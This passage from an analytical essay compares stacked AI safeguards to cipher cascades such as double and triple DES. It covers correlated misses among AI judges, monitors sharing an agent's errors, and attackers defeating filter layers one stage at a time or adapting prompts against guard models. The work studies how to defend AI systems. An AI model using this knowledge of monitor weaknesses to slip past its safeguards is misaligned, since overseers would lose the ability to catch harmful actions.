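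These effective votes are calculated differently from Yang's effective layers, and Kohli's formula would give Haiku and Opus 1.40 votes instead of 1.32 layers. By design, Kohli's test also included many items on which the 100 people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may reflect unclear questions more than a flaw the models share.

Other studies confirm that choosing models from different families does little to ensure that they make different errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families on a mixture of questions. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

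Choosing models by how differently they behave may work better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had 38 models answer open-ended prompts and measured how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together. The more space it saves, the more patterns the answers share. On ten unrelated benchmarks, they then measured how often pairs of the same models gave the same wrong answer, beyond what chance and especially tempting wrong answers would explain. This excess was about half as large among the pairs with the least similar writing as among those with the most similar, so choosing dissimilar models reduced shared errors but did not eliminate them.

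Rules differ from language models more fundamentally because they have no training data to share. Ghanem argues that such fixed checks can restore independence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. This fits Yang's two main findings about the rules, that they overlapped little with the judges and did poorly on unfamiliar actions.

Yang's study leaves out another possible overlap, between the judge and the agent, because its test actions did not come from an agent making its own mistakes. In practice, the agent is a language model too, and a judge may share the misunderstanding that led it to propose a harmful action. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, where nine models marked other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that tended to make the same mistakes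 as the judge, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

### Whether stronger models share more mistakes

If models' mistakes overlap more as the models become more capable, replacing a judge with a better model could add less protection than the new model's accuracy suggests. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. They measured how much the models agreed beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

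Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was 2.2 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy.

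The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a joint miss rate. The important figure for a stack is how often both judges miss the same dangerous action, because the action gets through whether or not they misjudged it in the same way.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, questioned whether these studies had found anything beyond shared difficulty. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. They analysed the same kind of data with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty, as Eckhardt and Lee had done for software. Much of the apparent excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

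However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, this method treats the questions in it as hard and finds no excess correlation. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, they found almost no excess correlation. It reappeared as they added models from other developers. They could not tell whether the models in that dataset were independent or so alike that the method could not detect their correlation.

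Kohli's study avoids this circularity by using disagreement among people to measure difficulty. Measured this way, difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, or 14% with a finer scale. These estimates may be too low, because questions that divide people aren't necessarily hard for models. In Yang's study, difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on the scoring and on which other checks Yang used to measure difficulty.

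Whatever the cause, 29 dangerous actions got past both Haiku and Opus, but the cause matters when choosing a fix. A judge with different training may catch actions that these two miss out of shared habit. It is less likely to help with actions that are hard for any judge to recognise.

The evidence that stronger models share more mistakes comes mainly from multiple-choice tests of models available by early 2025. Chen's results suggest that such tests can hide joint failures, because when many models take a test, one may pick the right answer by luck. Of 79 multiple-choice science questions, none was missed by every model. When Chen removed the answer choices and had the models write their own answers, ten were missed by every model.

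Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including several models released in 2026. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlation between each pair of models predicted 2.3%. The gap between the actual and predicted rates grew as Chen added models, as one would expect if a few problems are too hard for every model. However, mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, and 17 problems is a small number. Chen's results show that recent models still fail together, but not whether the overlap is growing.

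### Votes among AI-written programs

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, this time using AI programmers. They gave the same specification to five coding agents, running 23 language models between them, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

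More than half of the 48 programs never failed, but the failures of the rest overlapped heavily. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. But when the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Changing the programming language or the coding agent did not prevent this mistake.

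Majority votes still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs in a million, and the average trio failed on 131. However, one program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures. Without that program, the average was about 173, so voting helped mostly by overruling one very bad program. Voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst trios failed on 419 inputs.

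A broader test gave a similar result. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examined solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models in five languages. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that improvement. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

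If each safety judge on a panel has a veto, a single correct judge is enough to stop a dangerous action. In a majority vote, the other judges can overrule the correct one, so results about votes can understate how useful a panel with vetoes is. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

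Vetoes also add false alarms. In Yang's main test, Sonnet wrongly flagged 4 of the 379 harmless actions, Opus 16 and Haiku 18. If any one of the three could stop an action, they would stop between 18 and 38 harmless ones, or roughly 5% to 10%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

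## Where the comparison between ciphers and safety layers holds and where it breaks

The work needed to defeat several protections multiplies only if an attacker cannot make progress against any one of them alone and the protections share no weakness.

Suppose that two filters each let through one attempt in a hundred, and an attacker keeps trying at random.

- If the filters err independently and the attacker learns only whether an attempt got past both, success takes 10,000 attempts on average, or 13.3 bits of work.
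- If the attacker can beat each filter separately and then combine the two solutions, success takes about 100 + 100 = 200 attempts, or 7.6 bits.
- If both filters miss exactly the same attempts, success takes 100 attempts, or 6.6 bits.

Double DES fails the first condition even though its keys are independent, because the attacker can search for them separately.

Two AI judges can also fail together because their errors are correlated. If both miss the same dangerous actions, those actions get through even when nobody is attacking, so preventing an attacker from working on the judges separately would not fix the problem.

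Triple DES with three independent keys does not meet the second condition. All three stages use 64-bit blocks, so the number of stages makes no difference to an attacker who waits for matching blocks, as in Sweet32.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) describes how added protections can fail to multiply in a group of interchangeable servers. If each of N servers has a different password, an attacker needs N times the effort to guess them all. The effort adds up rather than multiplying because the attacker can guess the passwords one at a time. If all the servers have the same back door, breaking into the rest after the first takes hardly any extra effort. And if the servers are so closely connected that one corrupted server can subvert all of them, each added server gives the attacker another way in.

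Littlewood and Strigini discuss another paper's definition, which calls two methods independent if breaking one gives no information that helps to break the other. They criticise it for ignoring other reasons why both methods might fail. Two encryptions under separate keys meet this definition, but the work of breaking them can still add instead of multiplying.

### What the AI experiments tested

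Most of the measurements of AI safeguards concern shared weaknesses:

| Protections | Can an attacker work on one part alone? | Do the parts share a weakness? |
|---|---|---|
| Double DES | Yes | The attack does not need one |
| Triple DES, three keys | Partly, by splitting one key from the other two | Yes, the 64-bit block |
| Two AI judges (Yang) | Not tested | Yes, their misses overlap heavily |
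| Rules and one AI judge (Yang) | Not tested | Little overlap on a fixed set of actions |
| Seven safeguards (Alotaibi and Ahmed) | Not measured directly | Failures overlap, largely because some requests are easier to get answered |

Yang's study had no adversary, so it cannot show whether one could beat the checks separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed used adversaries, but they compared success rates, not the effort needed to reach a given rate. Testing whether work multiplies would require measuring how many attempts it takes to beat each layer alone and how many it takes to beat the whole stack. In their literature review, Alotaibi and Ahmed mention published work in which researchers defeated a layered safeguard pipeline stage by stage.

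Filters have one advantage over double DES because a single prompt has to get past all of them at once, and wording that passes one may trigger another. In double DES, any first key can go with any second key, so an attacker who has found both has no work left to do. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a prompt fluent enough to pass a likelihood filter has no special advantage against a guard model. Combining two prompts that each pass one filter may therefore take much more work than finding them. But developers can't count on this, because the six-layer stack in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment let through more attacks than expected from separate tests, although luck in the searches may explain part of the gap.

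### Random keys and learned behaviour

A cipher's users can replace its key at any time without changing the cipher, but a filter has no equivalent of a key. Its behaviour comes from training, so its mistakes remain until someone retrains or adjusts it. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until the owner fixes it.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the company can often fix a weakness in its classifiers within one to ten days, but that a more fundamental one may need weeks or months of work on new defences. Dung and Mai suggest keeping other alignment methods in reserve, so that developers can switch to them if a serious problem appears.

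The secret is also harder to identify in an AI system than in a cipher. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) explains that security engineers can usually separate a system's design from the private data inside it. In a learned model, however, the training data helps determine how the system works.

Cryptographers can prove things about ciphers because they start from a precise assumption, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), it is unclear what the corresponding assumption could be for AI agents, which makes provable defences very hard to build. Nobody has an equivalent of the ideal-cipher proofs for a stack of filters, so there is no proven lower limit on the work needed to beat one.

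### Checking whether an attack has worked

An attacker can check a guessed key almost perfectly by trying it on another known block, but harm is much harder to judge. In three samples of 120 answers from the seven-safeguard experiment, two automated graders agreed 78% to 87% of the time on whether the attack had succeeded. The researcher who labelled answers by hand later relabelled 124 of them and gave the same verdict on 93%. A measured miss rate therefore depends partly on the grader.

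This uncertainty can hinder attackers too. Someone who finds a DES key can read the messages, so they know the attack worked, but someone who gets a dangerous answer out of a model may not know enough to tell whether it is correct. Anthropic reports that attacks that get past its classifiers can also make the model's answers substantially worse.

### Watching, limiting and banning users

An attacker can do nearly all the work of breaking double DES in private, but has to send each attempt to get answers from a commercial AI service to the company, which can respond. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the developer temporarily suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, warns them if they continue, and then bans them. The developer also adds newly discovered weaknesses to the training data for the model and its classifiers. Anthropic has planned a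 similar system of access controls and real-time filters, backed by slower monitoring and a rapid response to attacks that get through.

Limits on attempts can make a weak protection useful. A four-digit bank PIN has only 10,000 possible values, or about 13 bits, but a thief has little chance of guessing it if the bank blocks the card after three wrong tries. Similarly, if each attempt on an AI service has a 1% chance of success and the service bans an account after ten attempts, an attacker needs about ten accounts on average to succeed once.

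The service must first recognise the attempts, so a monitor that misses the same ones as the filters adds little. These measures also give no protection once a developer has released a model for anyone to run on their own computer.

Extra layers also have different drawbacks in ciphers and AI systems. Encrypting three times takes roughly three times as long as encrypting once, but the recipient still gets every message. AI filters take computing time too, though Anthropic describes the overhead of its classifiers as moderate. Their bigger drawback is often that they block harmless requests. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem in network security, where adding another intrusion detection system causes more false alarms.

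### What a veto guarantees

If every layer reads the same unchanged request and can only block it, a request gets through the stack only if it gets past every layer. The stack's miss rate therefore can't exceed the lowest miss rate of any single layer, whether or not the layers err independently. The order of the layers doesn't affect what gets through. Stream ciphers can also be reordered without effect, and Maurer and Massey proved that a cascade of them is at least as strong as its strongest member.

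Littlewood and Strigini give a tighter limit for two detectors, A and B. A tester sorts the attacks into types, takes the lower of the two miss rates for each type, and averages the results according to how common each type is:

joint miss rate ≤ Σ P(type) × min(m_A, m_B)

Suppose there are two equally common types of attack. Filter A misses 5% of the first type and 60% of the second, while filter B misses 50% and 10%. Overall, A misses 32.5% and B misses 30%, so from these averages alone we can guarantee only that the pair misses at most 30%. Calculating the limit separately for each type lowers it to (5% + 10%)/2 = 7.5%, still without assuming that the filters fail independently. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini want testers to report how well a detector handles each type of attack, not only an average.

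The guarantee can fail if a layer changes the text. For example, a sanitiser that removes suspicious material may also remove safety instructions that a later guard relies on (*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, 2026). That guard's earlier test results then no longer apply. Similarly, in Maurer and Massey's four-letter ciphers, the first cipher spoiled the protection of the second. A filter that reads the request before anything changes it keeps its guarantee, because no later layer can restore a request it has blocked.

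A layer that chooses between answers can make a model less safe. The aggregator in the seven-safeguard experiment takes a majority vote, so it can release an answer where the model alone would have refused. On 100 prompts from the search against the aggregator, Llama-2 gave 42 harmful answers without it and 53 with it. The increase could be due to chance, and on Vicuna the aggregator reduced harmful answers from 74 to 60 in the same comparison.

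An adaptive adversary also weakens the guarantee. Any prompt that gets past a stack of pure vetoes must still get past the strictest layer, but that layer's miss rate was measured only on the test prompts. The guard model around Vicuna let through 3% of attempts by one adversary and 19% by another. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that models of redundant components assume a fixed mix of demands, whereas an attacker chooses the inputs and can look for what the layers have in common.

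The guard model's 3% against the long search and the priming prompt's 7% against the short search therefore don't guarantee that the pair will never let through more than 7%. The priming prompt changes the model's instructions, and either adversary could search again for prompts that beat both protections.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and secret safeguards

Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if an enemy steals it. Claude Shannon later restated this as "the enemy knows the system being used". For a stack of safeguards, this means assuming that the attacker knows which layers are present and how they work. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their safeguards under this assumption. Darapaneni and colleagues apply it to the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and advise against putting anything critical in them.

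Hall and colleagues accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection. A flaw exists whether or not the owner describes the system, and openness lets more people find and report it.

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) supports this view with a mathematical model. Some hackers in the model report the flaws they find, while others exploit them. Both kinds are equally skilled, but exploiting a flaw usually pays better. Each hacker chooses one system to examine, and closed systems cost more to examine than open ones. This extra cost deters more of the hackers who would report a flaw, because they have less to gain. If there are enough hackers, the first one to find a flaw is therefore more likely to exploit it if the system is closed.

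The number of hackers matters because, if there are few, none may examine a closed system. If an average of five hackers examine a system, the chance that none do is below 1%. The proof also assumes that at least some of the hackers who report flaws can examine open systems at no cost, though Park and Park expect the result to hold in practice without this assumption. They do not model what happens after a hacker finds a flaw, including how long the owner takes to fix it.

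Slow repairs are one reason AI safeguards may have to rely partly on secrecy. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity might be a better comparison than computer security, because biosecurity vulnerabilities are also difficult to fix. Another reason is that a filter has no key that its developer could keep secret while publishing everything else. Anyone with a complete copy of the filter could test it in private, where the developer could not watch or ban them.

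Developers often train or adjust AI systems to score well on some measure. Hall and colleagues also argue that people who know the measure may learn to game it, so publishing it can make the system less useful. They know of no good parallel for this problem in security research.

Anthropic removed material from the public version of its safeguards report, partly to withhold information that could help attackers, but it also pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Park and Park count such payments as a form of openness because the money encourages people to examine a system and report what they find. Combining secrecy with paid testing seems a reasonable compromise, provided the company does not count secrecy as an extra layer. Secrecy is a weakness the layers share, since one leak could expose several of them at once.

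### How far to trust the comparison

The best argument for the comparison is that people make the same claim about safety layers that they once made about double DES, and cryptographers have worked out in detail how that claim can fail. Dung and Mai contrast techniques whose failures are independent with techniques whose failures are perfectly correlated, but neither case covers an attacker who beats the techniques one at a time. Someone who studied only error correlations could miss this possibility, which is hard to overlook after seeing how double DES fails.

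The strength of both ciphers and filters is also hard to measure. Maurer and Massey distinguish the intrinsic difficulty of breaking a cipher, which is fixed but usually unknown, from the difficulty of breaking it with the best known method, which can fall as people discover better ones. Tests of a filter likewise measure how it performs against the attacks someone has tried, and a better attack may do more damage.

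A critic can reply that the results about ciphers do not carry over to safety layers. The meet-in-the-middle attack relies on an intermediate block, and a filter that only allows or rejects a request does not produce one. A second DES key adds one bit of security, measured in cipher operations, so this reply holds that the figure does not predict how much a second filter will add.

The comparison could also lead developers to the wrong remedy. Cryptographers dealt with the weaknesses of triple DES by moving to AES, a single better cipher. AI developers have no equivalent. Dung and Mai argue that no single technique is dependable enough for catastrophic risks, so developers need several. Nobody would want a cipher that an attacker could break half the time, but a filter that stops only half of attacks may be worth having if the service bans people who keep trying.

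Yang also warns about borrowing ideas from redundancy engineering. The study measured whether rules and AI judges make different mistakes, but it did not test whether rules are cheaper to run and audit, or whether they cannot recognise some threats that a judge can. This last question does not arise for ciphers, because every stage of a cascade can encrypt any block.

These are good reasons not to borrow numbers from cryptography, but a defender of the comparison can reply that the two conditions still apply. Anyone who claims that a stack's protections multiply must show that the layers share no important weakness and that an attacker can't beat them separately. This reply is convincing because the lack of a dependable single safeguard explains why developers want protections to multiply, without showing that they do.
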